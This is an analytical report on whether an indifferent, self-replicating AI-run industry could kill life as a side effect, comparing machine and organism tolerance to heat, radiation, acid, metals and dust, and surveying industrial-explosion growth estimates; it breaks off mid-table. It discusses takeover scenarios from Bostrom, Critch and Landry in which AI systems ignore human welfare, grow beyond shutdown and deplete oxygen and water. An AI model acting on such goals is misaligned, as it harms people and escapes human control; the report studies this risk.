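# Industrial byproducts and environmental conditions that machines tolerate and life does not

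## The claim that machine industry would harm life as a side effect

Some researchers who study advanced AI expect that machines will run mines, factories and power plants without people. A few of them argue that such an industry, if it grew large enough, could make the Earth unlivable without anyone intending it. Its fumes, waste water and heat would build up until plants, animals and people died, while the machines kept working. Unlike most other arguments that connect AI with human extinction, this one doesn't involve a hostile act.

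Machine industry means mines, power plants, factories and computers that build, run and repair themselves without human labour. No such industry exists yet. An indifferent expansion is growth of machine industry under systems that give no weight to whether organisms survive. A byproduct is any unintended substance, heat flow or change to the landscape that industry causes. The biosphere is all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil they live in.

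### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Industry changes the environment that machines and organisms share.
2. Machines withstand wider changes in that environment than organisms do.
3. The systems that direct the industry give organisms no weight.
4. The industry grows large enough for the changes to be lethal.

If all four hold, organisms die and nobody has attacked them.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise that industry changes air, water and soil, because existing industry already does. An industry could avoid this only by keeping its wastes in closed loops or doing its polluting work off the planet.

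The claim depends on machines having a wider tolerance range than organisms for the particular condition that industry changes. A tolerance range is the span of a condition, such as temperature or oxygen level, within which a machine works or an organism lives. Machines don't always have the wider range. For example, a probe that survives the vacuum of space may still corrode in damp, salty air. Where machines break down before organisms do, whoever runs them has a selfish reason to clean up, and life benefits incidentally.

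The premise about indifference is the most philosophical part of the argument. Its usual support comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose reasoning John Danaher summarised for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies as three theses. They are that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, that high intelligence has no necessary connection with benevolence (the orthogonality thesis), and that a superintelligence has reason to acquire resources without limit, whatever its final goals (the instrumental convergence thesis). If the theses are right, an indifferent system is possible and would have the means and motive to build industry. They do not establish whether the systems that people actually build will be indifferent. The premise fails if people keep control of the industry, or if the systems in charge care about organisms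 even slightly, since slight concern could be enough for them to install filters that take few resources. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen defend a stronger, evolutionary version of the argument, in which selection among machines takes the place of indifference.

The last premise is false if growth stops early for lack of ore, energy or permission. It is also false if pollution per unit of output falls as fast as output rises. An industry a hundred times today's size, with a hundredth of the emissions per tonne of product, would pollute as much as today's.

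### Attack, taking and byproducts

An AI-run industry could kill people by attacking them, by taking the land, energy or matter they need, or through its byproducts. The four premises concern only byproducts, but the same physical event can often fit all three descriptions.

Suppose machines cover farmland in a river valley with solar panels, and the people there starve. The system directing the machines may have wanted them dead and chosen the fields because food grew there. Or it may have wanted electricity and chosen the fields because they were flat, sunny and close to a road, without intending to harm anyone. The harm is a byproduct if the machines left enough fields to feed everyone, but the crops failed because soil from the building sites washed into the river and the factories that refine the silicon leaked acid into the irrigation water.

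A rough way to distinguish attacks, the taking of resources and harm from byproducts is to ask what the industry would give up if it stopped causing deaths. An attacker would give up its whole purpose, and a system that took a valley to generate electricity would give up that electricity. An industry whose byproducts were deadly would often need only abatement, meaning equipment or practices that capture or prevent a pollutant at its source, such as a settling pond below a building site. Waste heat is an exception, since nearly all the energy that industry uses ends as heat and no filter removes it. For most pollutants, though, the argument depends heavily on complete indifference, because a system that cared about people a little would probably use abatement, even if it still took a continent from them.

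### Bostrom's tiled planet and Critch's production web

The best-known statement of this claim is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). As quoted on the website Quotewise, Bostrom writes that humanity may die of the habitat destruction that follows when an AI starts building across the whole planet. Perhaps within days or weeks, nanotech factories would "tile all of the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing facilities" and rocket launchers.

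The harm in this passage comes mostly from machines taking land and resources, rather than from their byproducts. The passage does mention cooling towers, which release heat, but on a planet with no open ground left, people would probably starve or lose their homes before the heat mattered. The same is true of a more recent restatement in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), where a superintelligence covers the planet with data centres and energy plant. That work also cites *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy and colleagues, in which AIs take all the sun's light and leave none for organic life. Byproducts therefore have an independent role mainly when industry is of intermediate size, and people still have enough land and light to live on but may not have air and water fit for them.

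Andrew Critch's 2021 version, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, comes closer to the byproduct claim. In it, he tells the story of a "production web". Companies adopt software to do managers' work, and those that don't automate fall behind. The mostly automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually they need no input from outside the web. Each firm roughly maximises production in its own sector, and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. For a while, people enjoy plentiful cheap goods. By the time they agree that the firms' objectives are bad for them, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too important to meeting basic needs for anyone to shut them down. Resources that humans need but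 machines don't then gradually dwindle. Critch's examples are "arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen".

Critch tells the story three times with the same ending. He automates managers first in one version, automates engineers first in another, and lets the banks adapt in the third. He argues that competitive pressure to produce leads to this ending whichever firm or system takes each step. His indifference premise therefore requires only that firms which spend resources on people's behalf fall behind those that don't, whereas Bostrom's relies on a single mind taking over the world with goals that leave people out.

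Industry could deplete the resources on Critch's list by using them or by damaging them as a byproduct. A factory can cover arable land or make the land beside it salty, and an industry can pump a river dry or pollute it. Oxygen is a borderline case. Furnaces consume it as an input, but this report counts its loss as a byproduct because nobody sets out to deplete the atmosphere. Critch explains in some detail why automated firms might ignore such losses, but he gives no quantities and doesn't explain how any of the three resources would run out.

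### Why size matters

Whether the losses kill anyone depends on how big the industry gets. Acid from one smelter spoils one valley, but industry would have to grow far beyond its present size to endanger the whole biosphere. That growth is worth taking seriously because factories that can build factories multiply by doubling. If every plant builds one copy of itself a year, one plant becomes 1,024 in ten years.

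Ordinary industry cannot do this for long, because new factories need new workers. Machine industry would make its own, but only if it made them faster than they wore out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, write this condition down for humanoid robots. Robot-built growth feeds itself only when

P = (r/δ) · exp(K·a) > 1,

where r is the baseline rate at which each robot produces further robots, δ is the rate at which robots retire, a is the number of robots in billions, and K describes how productivity per robot changes as the stock grows. Take K as zero for simplicity. If each robot then builds a fifth of a robot a year and a quarter of the stock wears out, the population shrinks when left to itself, however clever the robots are. The paper's scenario of 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050 works out at one doubling every 18 months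 on average, but it describes human-organised manufacturing, with the self-feeding process kept separate as a hypothesis.

Different kinds of damage can be compared at three scales of industry, 10, 250 and 2,500 times today's world total. Reaching S times today's industry takes log₂ S doublings, or about 3.3, 8 and 11.3 for these three scales. Growing from 250 to 2,500 times therefore takes as many doublings as growing from today's size to ten times it. Tenfold growth doesn't require machines that are indifferent to life. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

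### How fast an automated industry could double

Published estimates cluster around a year for an early, fully automated economy, and then spread out a great deal.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, reach roughly that figure and expect growth to speed up from there. They rely on Wright's law, which says that unit costs fall by a steady fraction each time cumulative production doubles. They estimate that the number of robots doubles one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Starting from a one-year doubling time, 11.3 doublings would then take between about two and eight years. This range depends heavily on the assumption that growth can keep speeding up without limit. One reader objected that the essay underestimates the minimum doubling time of a self-copying factory that runs on solar panels. Energy is a natural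 candidate for what sets that minimum, since a panel must generate as much energy as was used to make it before it provides any surplus.

Forethought's researchers have also considered even faster rates. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set. It describes a sequence that starts with AI directing human labour, moves to self-copying machines and ends with manufacturing at the scale of atoms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) derives doubling times of months from the return on investment in robots. It also notes that duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours and one marine bacterium in under ten minutes. These organisms show that fast copying is possible, but they are weak evidence of how fast a chip plant could be copied, because a chip plant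 has to make things that duckweed never needs.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has done the most detailed work with existing methods. For *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he combined US government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others with data on the equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out, then computed the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He assumes full automation and no other new technology. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, so at a wage of $30 an hour it repays its cost in about six weeks. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

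| What the calculation includes | Round-the-clock operation with realistic downtime | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Dearer mining and a move off fossil fuels | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment, six for buildings | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Part of the output goes to consumption | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

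Binder revised the calculation in May 2026 with more realistic robot and computing sectors, which lowered the rates moderately. A rougher version for 18 rich countries gave similar results. Excluding two countries with bad data, the results ranged from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

Binder finds that there is enough coal to keep burning it, but moves his modelled economy off fossil fuels because the climate damage would be catastrophic. A system indifferent to life would not share that reason, and on his figures it would grow faster by staying with fossil fuels. With today's methods and round-the-clock operation, the fossil-fuelled economy doubles in about 11 months, or about 14 if oil and gas become five times as expensive to extract. At projected 2030 costs, doubling takes about 17 months with nuclear power and about 18 with solar and batteries. Binder expects the gap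 to narrow as clean power gets cheaper.

All these rates apply to an economy already rebuilt around making machines, and growth would be slower at first. In his August article, Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double the first time, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double once and two more to double again.

### Objections to the estimates

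The most basic doubt is whether robots will do the physical work at all. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that grasping and walking, which people find easy, are hard for machines. In its numerical example, computers can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years but the physical work only after about 92. The inputs are illustrative and would be strange choices for a forecast. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year, about a hundredth of what a single server in Binder's model delivers, and grows by only about 20% a year. If it doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. The main disagreement is over how much computing an hour of physical work takes. The example assumes 10²¹ operations, nearly 300 times what Binder's central figure implies. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder concedes that computing costs 1,000 times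 higher could slow growth badly, though he expects them to fall. He doubts that chip production would hold everything else back, because chips are a small share of the capital required.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also asked who would buy all this output once robots had pushed down wages, and one doubted that endless doubling follows from normal economics at all. The question about demand is fair for an economy that serves consumers, but Critch's firms sell to one another. An indifferent expansion can do without customers as long as something in charge keeps choosing to build, which is a further assumption that input-output tables can't establish. Grilo (2026), in a repost of the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the broader criticism that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems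 right, though Binder does argue that a ban would be hard to sustain because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is a political judgement, and his tables don't bear on it.

The table below shows the time needed to reach each of the three sizes, assuming the doubling times are correct and leaving out the slow start. The last row represents today's economy, whose physical output doubles every few decades.

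| Doubling time | 10 times | 250 times | 2,500 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 9 months | 2.5 years | 6 years | 8.5 years |
| 1.2 years | 4 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 2.2 years | 7 years | 18 years | 25 years |
| 25 years | 83 years | 200 years | 280 years |

The columns further to the right are less reliable. Binder's estimates of how much harder mining becomes stop at an economy ten times today's size. Copper ore is already so poor at that point that he thinks smooth extrapolation probably fails. He expects aluminium to replace copper in most electrical uses, which helps, but 250 and 2,500 are well beyond anything he calculated.

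Scaling up today's industry by a single factor also ignores changes in what industry makes. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, primary metals make up 6.7% of output, compared with 0.6% in the United States today, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1%. Binder warns against reading these shares too literally, since prices would shift. Even so, an economy with ten times the output could smelt far more than ten times as much metal, and smelting is one of the more polluting industrial processes.

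## What machines can stand compared with what organisms can stand

More smelting means more acid, metal and heat. Whether these would kill organisms before they stopped machines varies from one condition to the next.

The table gives approximate limits. The figures for human heat tolerance, electronics in heat and most of the radiation row come from tests and models described later. The rest are rounded textbook values, useful only for their rough size. "Hardened" electronics are circuits designed for unusual heat or radiation. No single microbe has every strength in the fourth column, and the same is true of chips in the last column.

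| Condition | People | Staple crops | Hardiest microbes | Ordinary electronics | Hardened electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Wet-bulb limit 35 °C in theory, about 30–31 °C in some chamber tests | Grain set falls above roughly 30–35 °C during flowering | Growth up to about 122 °C | Ratings of 85–150 °C | 500 °C for up to a year |
| Oxygen (now 21% of air) | Fainting below about 10%, death in minutes below about 6% | Roots of most crops suffocate in flooded soil | Many need none | None needed | None needed |
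| Water | Death after a few days without it | Needed throughout growth | Needed for growth, but many survive drying | None needed; damp does harm | None needed; seals keep damp out |
| Ionizing radiation | About 4 Gy kills half of those exposed | Tens of Gy kill most cereals | 25,000 Gy wet, 140,000 Gy dried and frozen | Failures at about 110–165 Gy | Typical ratings of 1,000–10,000 Gy |
| Acidity | Death if blood falls below about pH 6.8 | Poor root growth below about soil pH 5 | Growth near pH 0 | Damage where wet acid reaches metal | Weeks in hot, dry acid gases |
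| Toxic metals | Safe limit for arsenic in water: 10 parts per billion | Stunting at around 100 parts per million of copper or nickel in soil | Growth in hundreds of parts per million of zinc | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Dust | Lung and heart disease over years | Less light reaches leaves | Little effect | Blocked fans, worn bearings, blinded cameras | Little effect on sealed parts |

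### The chemical reason for the difference

An organism stays alive through thousands of chemical reactions that run continuously in water. Proteins speed up these reactions, but a protein works only while its long chain stays folded in a particular shape. The folded form of a typical protein is more stable than the loose chain by only about 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole, whereas breaking a single bond between silicon atoms takes over 200. Moderate heat or acid can therefore unfold a protein and leave a silicon chip unchanged.

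Poisons exploit the same weakness. Mercury sticks to sulphur atoms in proteins and distorts them. Cyanide binds to an iron atom in the enzyme that cells use to consume oxygen, so an animal can suffocate with its lungs full of air. An electric motor has no enzymes to block. It is made of copper, steel, magnets and plastic insulation, solids that hardly react with anything at ordinary temperatures. (Liquid mercury does eat into aluminium, which is why airlines restrict it, but this takes direct contact.)

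A motor can also sit idle for a year and start again, while a person's brain begins to die within minutes of the heart stopping. A robot's battery is the part most like a living cell, because it depends on reactions in a liquid. Lithium-ion batteries deliver little power below about −20 °C and age quickly above 60 °C, so the battery may restrict a robot to a much narrower temperature range than its chips would.

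### Heat

People lose heat mainly through sweat, so the useful measure is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which shows how far evaporation can cool a surface. Skin has to stay at about 35 °C or below to draw heat out of a body at 37 °C, and at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C even soaked skin in a strong wind can't get cooler than that. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* traces the usual limit, six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, to Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber. Parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf have already come close to this temperature or briefly passed it, according to *Who Pays the Heat Debt?*. *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex* notes that the same limit applies to most warm-blooded animals.

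Measured limits are lower than the theoretical limit. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a review, reports that in climate chambers, volunteers' core temperature starts to climb and keeps climbing at about 30 to 31 °C wet-bulb under some protocols. The theory assumes a resting person and perfect evaporation, while the volunteers wear clothes, move about and have only ordinary indoor airflow. The chamber figure also marks the start of overheating, and death would take longer or need more heat.

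Dry heat lowers the wet-bulb limit further. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* models whether a person doing minimal daily activity, which releases about 155 watts of body heat, can keep their core below 38 °C for six hours. The limit falls from 33.3 °C wet-bulb in warm, humid conditions to 20.9 °C in the hottest, driest ones. When the air was 50 °C or hotter, the person could not stay below 38 °C at any humidity. Air hotter than skin heats the body directly, and a person can sweat only so fast. Limits are also lower for older people. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* gives survival limits of 25.8 to 34.1 °C wet-bulb for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones.

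The record for microbes is much higher because their proteins fold more tightly. The 122 °C in the table is for a species from a deep-sea vent, which grew at that temperature only under enough pressure to keep water liquid.

Electronics fail in heat for a different reason. Pradhan, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Materials for High Temperature Digital Electronics*, give upper limits of about 85 °C for commercial electronics, 125 °C for military and aerospace parts and 150 °C for cars. A transistor has to switch off as well as on, and heat shakes loose electrons that carry current when none should flow. Their number follows

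n ∝ T^1.5 · exp(−E/2kT),

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy needed to free an electron in the material. Between room temperature and 250 °C, the number in silicon rises by a factor of tens of thousands. Pradhan and colleagues put the practical limit near there and the absolute limit for silicon at around 400 °C. Some common solders melt at only 200 to 240 °C.

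In silicon carbide, E is about three times as large. According to the formula, silicon carbide at 500 °C therefore has roughly as many loose electrons as silicon at room temperature. This is why engineers favour it for Venus, where the surface is about 460 °C and the air pressure is some 90 times Earth's. The Soviet lander Venera 13 carried silicon electronics there in 1982, in a pressurised vessel filled with heat-absorbing salt. Its instruments lasted two hours, according to Physics Today's *Electronics robust enough for Venus*. NASA later tested two silicon carbide circuits in a chamber that reproduces conditions on the Venusian surface, and Semiconductor Today reports that they ran for 521 hours without cooling or protective packaging. A cable to the outside instruments short-circuited during the test, but neither chip failed, according to Physics Today's *Circuitry made robust enough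 for Venus*.

According to Pradhan and colleagues' review, other silicon carbide circuits have worked at 500 °C for up to a year, and packaged logic circuits have run at up to 961 °C for less than 150 hours. *Diamond Diode for Extreme Venus Environments* (2026) cites earlier diamond diodes that operated at up to 1,000 °C, but adds that long missions also need better packaging and connections.

These devices are a long way from a computer that could run a factory. NASA's *Prolonged 500 °C Operation of 100+ Transistor Silicon Carbide Integrated Circuits* describes chips with more than 100 transistors, while a current AI chip has tens of billions or more. Machine industry would mostly use silicon and cool it. Data centres today usually take in air at roughly 18 to 27 °C, a range people find comfortable, because busy chips heat themselves and warm air carries less of that heat away. In air at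 35 °C wet-bulb, the theoretical human limit, people without shelter would die. Operators would have to pay for more cooling, but evaporating water could still bring a cooling loop down to about 40 °C, well below the 85 °C rating of commercial parts.

### Oxygen, water, acid, metals and dust

Animals need oxygen to release energy from food. Some towns in the Andes lie at about 5,000 metres, where each breath contains as much oxygen as a breath of 11% oxygen would at sea level, and few people could live permanently on much less. Electric machines don't need oxygen, although furnaces and combustion engines do, and most metals last longer without it. Many microbes also live without oxygen, and it poisons some of them. NASA lists nine gases at the surface of Venus, none of which is oxygen, so an unprotected person would suffocate there even if the heat and pressure were bearable.

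Life needs liquid water for its chemical reactions. Drying stops all cells from growing but doesn't kill all of them. Rotifers and some nematode worms can lose their internal water, show no detectable metabolism and revive when wet, in some cases after thousands of years (Horne, Volpe et al., 2022, *Effects of Desiccation and Freezing on Microbial Ionizing Radiation Survivability*). Electronics last longer in dry air, because damp and sulphurous air corrodes their contacts.

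Acid changes the electric charges on a protein, which changes its shape. It also dissolves aluminium out of soil, which stunts roots. Microbes that grow near pH 0 survive by pumping acid out, which keeps their interiors far less acidic than the water around them. Acid damages machines mainly where water carries it to bare metal. The Venus circuits withstood hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride, which are highly corrosive, but at 460 °C there was no liquid water to help the gases corrode them.

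Toxic metals harm the body by replacing useful ones. Cadmium can replace zinc in an enzyme, and lead can replace calcium in bone and nerve. A few parts per billion in drinking water are enough to matter over a lifetime. A circuit board consists largely of copper and tin and often contains some of the same toxic metals, so it is almost unaffected by having them in its surroundings. This row of the table shows the widest gap between machines and people.

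Dust harms both organisms and machines. Particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres reach deep into the lungs and contribute to heart and lung disease, mostly over years. Dust also impairs machines with fans, bearings, cameras or solar panels, sometimes more quickly. NASA's InSight lander on Mars stopped working in 2022 because dust had covered its solar panels and it had no equipment to wipe them.

### Radiation in people, robots and microbes

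The gray (Gy) is one joule of absorbed radiation energy per kilogram. About 4 Gy, received over the whole body in a short time, kills roughly half of people who get no medical care. That much energy would warm water by only a thousandth of a degree. The dose kills because it breaks DNA in the fast-dividing cells of the bone marrow and gut, which the body can't do without for long.

Ordinary robots can survive radiation doses far above the limits set for people. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) cites a test in which Spot, a commercial robot dog, took 413 rem of gamma rays without failing. This is about 4.1 Gy, or 82 times a radiation worker's annual limit. The paper also reports that a small off-the-shelf computer began to malfunction at about 111 Gy. *Real-Time Avoidance of Ionising Radiation Using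 Layered Costmaps for Mobile Robots* (West, Wright and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on the robots that explored the damaged Fukushima reactors, the parts most likely to fail were the cameras and laser scanners, after about 120 Gy.

In *Radiation Tolerance Testing Methodology of Robotic Manipulator Prior to Nuclear Waste Handling*, Zhang, Hutson and colleagues (2020) tested a whole machine, an off-the-shelf industrial arm. It swept back and forth for hours beside a cobalt-60 source, with its hand receiving about 10 Gy an hour. After 16.8 hours of exposure and 164.55 Gy, an optical sensor that measures the angle of the last joint failed permanently, and the safety software locked the arm. Only one arm was tested, its other joints had received only 7 to 34 Gy by then, and the control cabinet stood behind concrete. The test therefore shows how much radiation the hand can tolerate but provides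 little evidence about the rest of the machine.

Radiation leaves trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers, makes rubber seals brittle and clouds optical parts. A machine can't reverse most of this damage itself, so engineers plan its lifetime around the total dose it can take. Lead or tungsten shielding can extend that lifetime, but it is heavy and a camera can't see through it. The other option is hardened parts, which West and colleagues warn can cost a thousand times as much as ordinary ones and may lack the computing power that modern robots need.

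Some microbes tolerate far more radiation than any of these machines. Horne and colleagues exposed bacteria and yeast to gamma rays and recorded the dose that sterilised a culture of ten million cells. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, reached its limit at 5,000 Gy in liquid, a yeast strain at 10,000 Gy, and *Deinococcus radiodurans*, the best-known radiation-resistant bacterium, at 25,000 Gy. When the researchers dried *Deinococcus* for five days and then froze it before irradiation, its limit rose to 140,000 Gy, about 850 times the dose at which the robot arm failed.

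The limit for microbes is the dose that leaves one survivor among ten million cells, which makes them look tougher in comparison with a robot tested on its own. *Basal DNA repair machinery is subject to positive selection in ionizing-radiation-resistant bacteria* gives 700 Gy as the dose that kills 90% of *E. coli*. Reducing ten million cells to one takes seven such doses, or 4,900 Gy, which matches the measured limit. A typical *E. coli* cell therefore dies at hundreds of grays, only a few times more than a small computer can take. In the experiments of Horne and colleagues, however, 37% of *Deinococcus* cells were still alive after 17,500 Gy, so that microbe's resistance doesn't depend on a few rare survivors.

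*Deinococcus* survives radiation by repairing its DNA. A dose of 17,500 Gy breaks each copy of its genome in about 200 places. Manganese compounds in the cell protect the repair proteins, and each cell holds four to eight identical copies of its genome, so there is usually an intact copy of each broken stretch to work from. Spores of *Bacillus* bacteria have similar manganese compounds but only one or two genome copies, and about 12,000 Gy generally sterilises them. Chips have no comparable repair system. When a dose is spread over years, a cell that stays wet and active has time to repair itself, but the damage to a machine mostly adds up.

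### The Chernobyl roof

In September 1986, soldiers with shovels cleared radioactive debris from the roof of Chernobyl's third reactor unit after machines had failed to finish the job. This seems at first to be strong evidence against the idea that machines tolerate more than people do.

Yuri Semiolenko, the official responsible for decontaminating Chernobyl, later told a robotics conference that his teams had tried everything from converted moon rovers to radio-controlled bulldozers. The machines failed because of radiation, moisture and debris (Anderson, *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup*). According to Chernobyl History's *Cleaning of the 3-rd Chernobyl power unit*, a defence ministry commission at first refused to send troops, but the government overruled it because remote-controlled machines couldn't do the work. Each soldier had a dose limit of 20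 rem, about 0.2 Gy.

Accounts of why the machines failed don't fully agree. Valery Legasov, a chemist who helped lead the Soviet response, said in 1987 that in very high radiation "the robot ceased to be a robot", according to a Gizmodo article on the roughly 60 robots sent to the site. In the recordings translated as *Tape 4 Side B* (2020), he says that some foreign robots couldn't get over the rubble and others lost control when gamma rays disabled their electronics. The CIA's *Soviet Use of Imported and Domestic Robots for Chernobyl' Cleanup Operations* (1987), which analysts had not fully evaluated, attributes the burnout of the West German machines to fluctuations in the power supply. These causes could all have affected different robots, and only some of them involve radiation.

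The dose figures also make radiation a poor explanation for why soldiers succeeded. Anderson puts the dose rate in the ruin at 1,000 rads (10 Gy) an hour, the same rate as in the robot arm test. A person would reach 4 Gy in 24 minutes, while the arm's hand lasted over 16 hours. Gizmodo's *A Museum of Robotic Equipment* gives higher figures for the roof, 3,000 roentgens an hour at times and up to 10,000 in places. At the upper figure, around 90 Gy an hour, a person would reach 4 Gy in under three minutes, and the hand would last nearly two hours. The electronics of 1986 may have been less resistant, but people would have had to be about 40 times as resistant as they are to match the modern arm.

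The army got round this by using many people. *Footage of Chernobyl Biorobots Cleaning the Roof*, on the film-history site History vs. Hollywood, reports that 3,828 soldiers each spent no more than two minutes on the roof. If that is right, the shovelling took at most 128 hours. At 10 Gy an hour, the soldiers' combined dose would have been up to 1,300 Gy, enough to destroy about eight arms like the one in the test. Two minutes at that rate also exceeds the 20-rem limit, so either the usual stint was shorter or the usual dose rate was lower.

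People were better than robots at climbing over rubble, picking up awkward lumps of graphite and leaving quickly. Robots have since improved at these tasks, but the case is still relevant to machine industry, which would have to repair itself in whatever surroundings it created. Its machines would need to be able to move around a contaminated site as well as withstand it.

### Storing, running and making a machine

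Both machines and organisms can tolerate more when inactive, so comparing a stored machine with an active animal makes machines look tougher than they are. A switched-off chip can usually be stored at temperatures between about −65 and 150 °C, a wider range than most chips can work in. The 140,000 Gy record was set by inactive bacteria that had been dried and frozen, and a grain of wheat can survive a winter that would kill the growing plant.

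Machines need the most tightly controlled conditions while they are being made. A cubic metre of ordinary room air can hold about 35 million particles half a micrometre across or larger. In a common grade of chip-factory cleanroom, it may contain no more than 3,520, and the limit is far lower in the strictest areas, since one speck can ruin a circuit whose features are thousands of times smaller than a hair. The rinsing water has to be purer than any drinking water. Chip makers try to keep metal contamination to around one part per trillion, about a ten-thousandth of the usual safety limit for arsenic. They also keep the temperature steady to within a small fraction of a degree during the most sensitive steps.

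Machine industry can tolerate only the conditions that all its essential parts can tolerate, from mining robots and power lines to chip factories. But a chip factory already makes its own clean air and water indoors from supplies that don't meet its standards, so the industry would not necessarily have to keep the Earth's air and water clean for its own sake. Dirtier surroundings would require more filters and energy. People could live behind filters too, but the world's wheat fields and forests are too large to enclose.

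Harsh surroundings could still stop the industry from growing just by wearing machines out faster. Under the growth condition of Zaccone and colleagues, again assuming constant productivity, robots that each build half a robot a year and last five years have a ratio of 2.5, so their population grows. If dust and corrosion cut their working life to 18 months, the ratio drops to 0.75 and the population shrinks.

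### Where the premise holds

Only two of the seven rows describe a condition that machines can withstand and no active life can. No cell can grow without liquid water, and no known organism can grow above about 122 °C, but suitable electronics keep running in both conditions. It would take an enormous change to produce either condition across the whole planet.

Machines can tolerate a lack of oxygen, moderate heat, acid and toxic metals at levels that kill people, large animals and crops, but so can many microbes. An industry that poisoned every field and river would leave plenty of bacteria alive, and some would thrive on the waste. Radiation follows the same pattern, and the order is unusually clear. As the dose rises, it kills people first, then most cereals, then disables ordinary chips and then hardened chips. The bacterium *Deinococcus* survives higher doses than any of these.

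Organisms need damp air, but it damages bare electronics. Finished machines tolerate dust about as well as organisms do, but machines still being made in the factory tolerate it far less well. A machine industry would have to spend the most on protection there.

These results are much stronger evidence that industry could kill people by accident than that it could sterilise the Earth. It could do so without creating conditions that the human body can't survive, because crops can fail under milder ones. A few days of heat during flowering can ruin a harvest while the farmers are only uncomfortable, and acid soil can ruin one without their feeling any effect.

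## Corrosion and whether machines would prefer dry or inert air

The water and oxygen in damp air keep organisms alive but rust machines. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Forrest Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, concludes that a machine industry would be better off without them. It holds that artificial life forms "would rather prevent oxygenation (rust)", and that an AI might make oxygen and water scarcer to keep its hardware working. "Prefer" may mean only that a machine lasts longer or costs less to run in dry air, and whatever directs the machine could act on that difference.

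Engineers have good data on how much longer machines last in dry air. Whether anyone would dry a planet for that benefit depends on what the alternatives cost.

### How steel rusts

Rusting works much like a battery. *Polyester-Based Coatings for Corrosion Protection* describes a corrosion cell as an anode, a cathode and an electrolyte, a liquid that carries charge and touches the metal. On a steel beam outdoors, the electrolyte is a film of water that is often too thin to see. At one spot on the surface, the anode, iron atoms dissolve into the film and each leaves two electrons behind:

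Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻

The electrons travel through the steel to another spot, the cathode, where oxygen dissolved in the film takes them up:

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

The dissolved iron and the hydroxide (OH⁻) combine in the water, and more oxygen turns the product into rust. Corrosion needs water to complete the circuit and oxygen to take up the electrons, although other reactions can also take them up, usually much more slowly. Either dry air or oxygen-free air is therefore normally enough to protect steel.

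Salt speeds up rusting because it draws water out of the air, makes the film of water on the metal conduct better and breaks down the metal's protective layers. Sulphur dioxide, which comes mostly from smelting and from burning coal and oil, dissolves in the film and makes it acidic. It also forms iron sulphate within the rust, which can release acid again later, so a small amount of sulphur can do damage repeatedly. *Annual Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel Worldwide* (Chico, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2017) pooled measurements from three international programmes covering 38 countries. It states that corrosion is negligible in perfectly dry air and becomes serious in damp air only when the air is also polluted, most commonly with salt or sulphur dioxide.

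Critical humidity is the relative humidity above which a metal surface holds enough water for corrosion to speed up sharply. ISO 9223, the international standard that classifies air by how corrosive it is, uses 80%. *Atmospheric Corrosion of Different Steel Types in Urban and Marine Exposure* uses the same figure for its city site but 60% for its coastal one, because salt absorbs water even from drier air.

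Relative humidity also falls when air warms, even if the air loses no water. If air at 20 °C and 80% relative humidity warms to 25 °C, its relative humidity drops to about 59%, and at 30 °C it is about 44%. A running computer therefore slightly lowers the relative humidity of the air around it, while a cold, idle machine can collect dew.

### Measured rates of rusting

ISO 9223 sorts air into six classes by how much thickness bare carbon steel loses in its first year outdoors. The upper limits are 1.3 micrometres (µm) for class C1, 25 for C2, 50 for C3, 80 for C4, 200 for C5 and 700 for CX, the extreme class. The table gives measurements that Chico and colleagues collected. "Wet" is the share of the year with humidity above 80% and temperature above freezing, and deposits are in milligrams per square metre per day.

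| Site | Wet | Sulphur dioxide | Chloride from salt | Steel lost in first year | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
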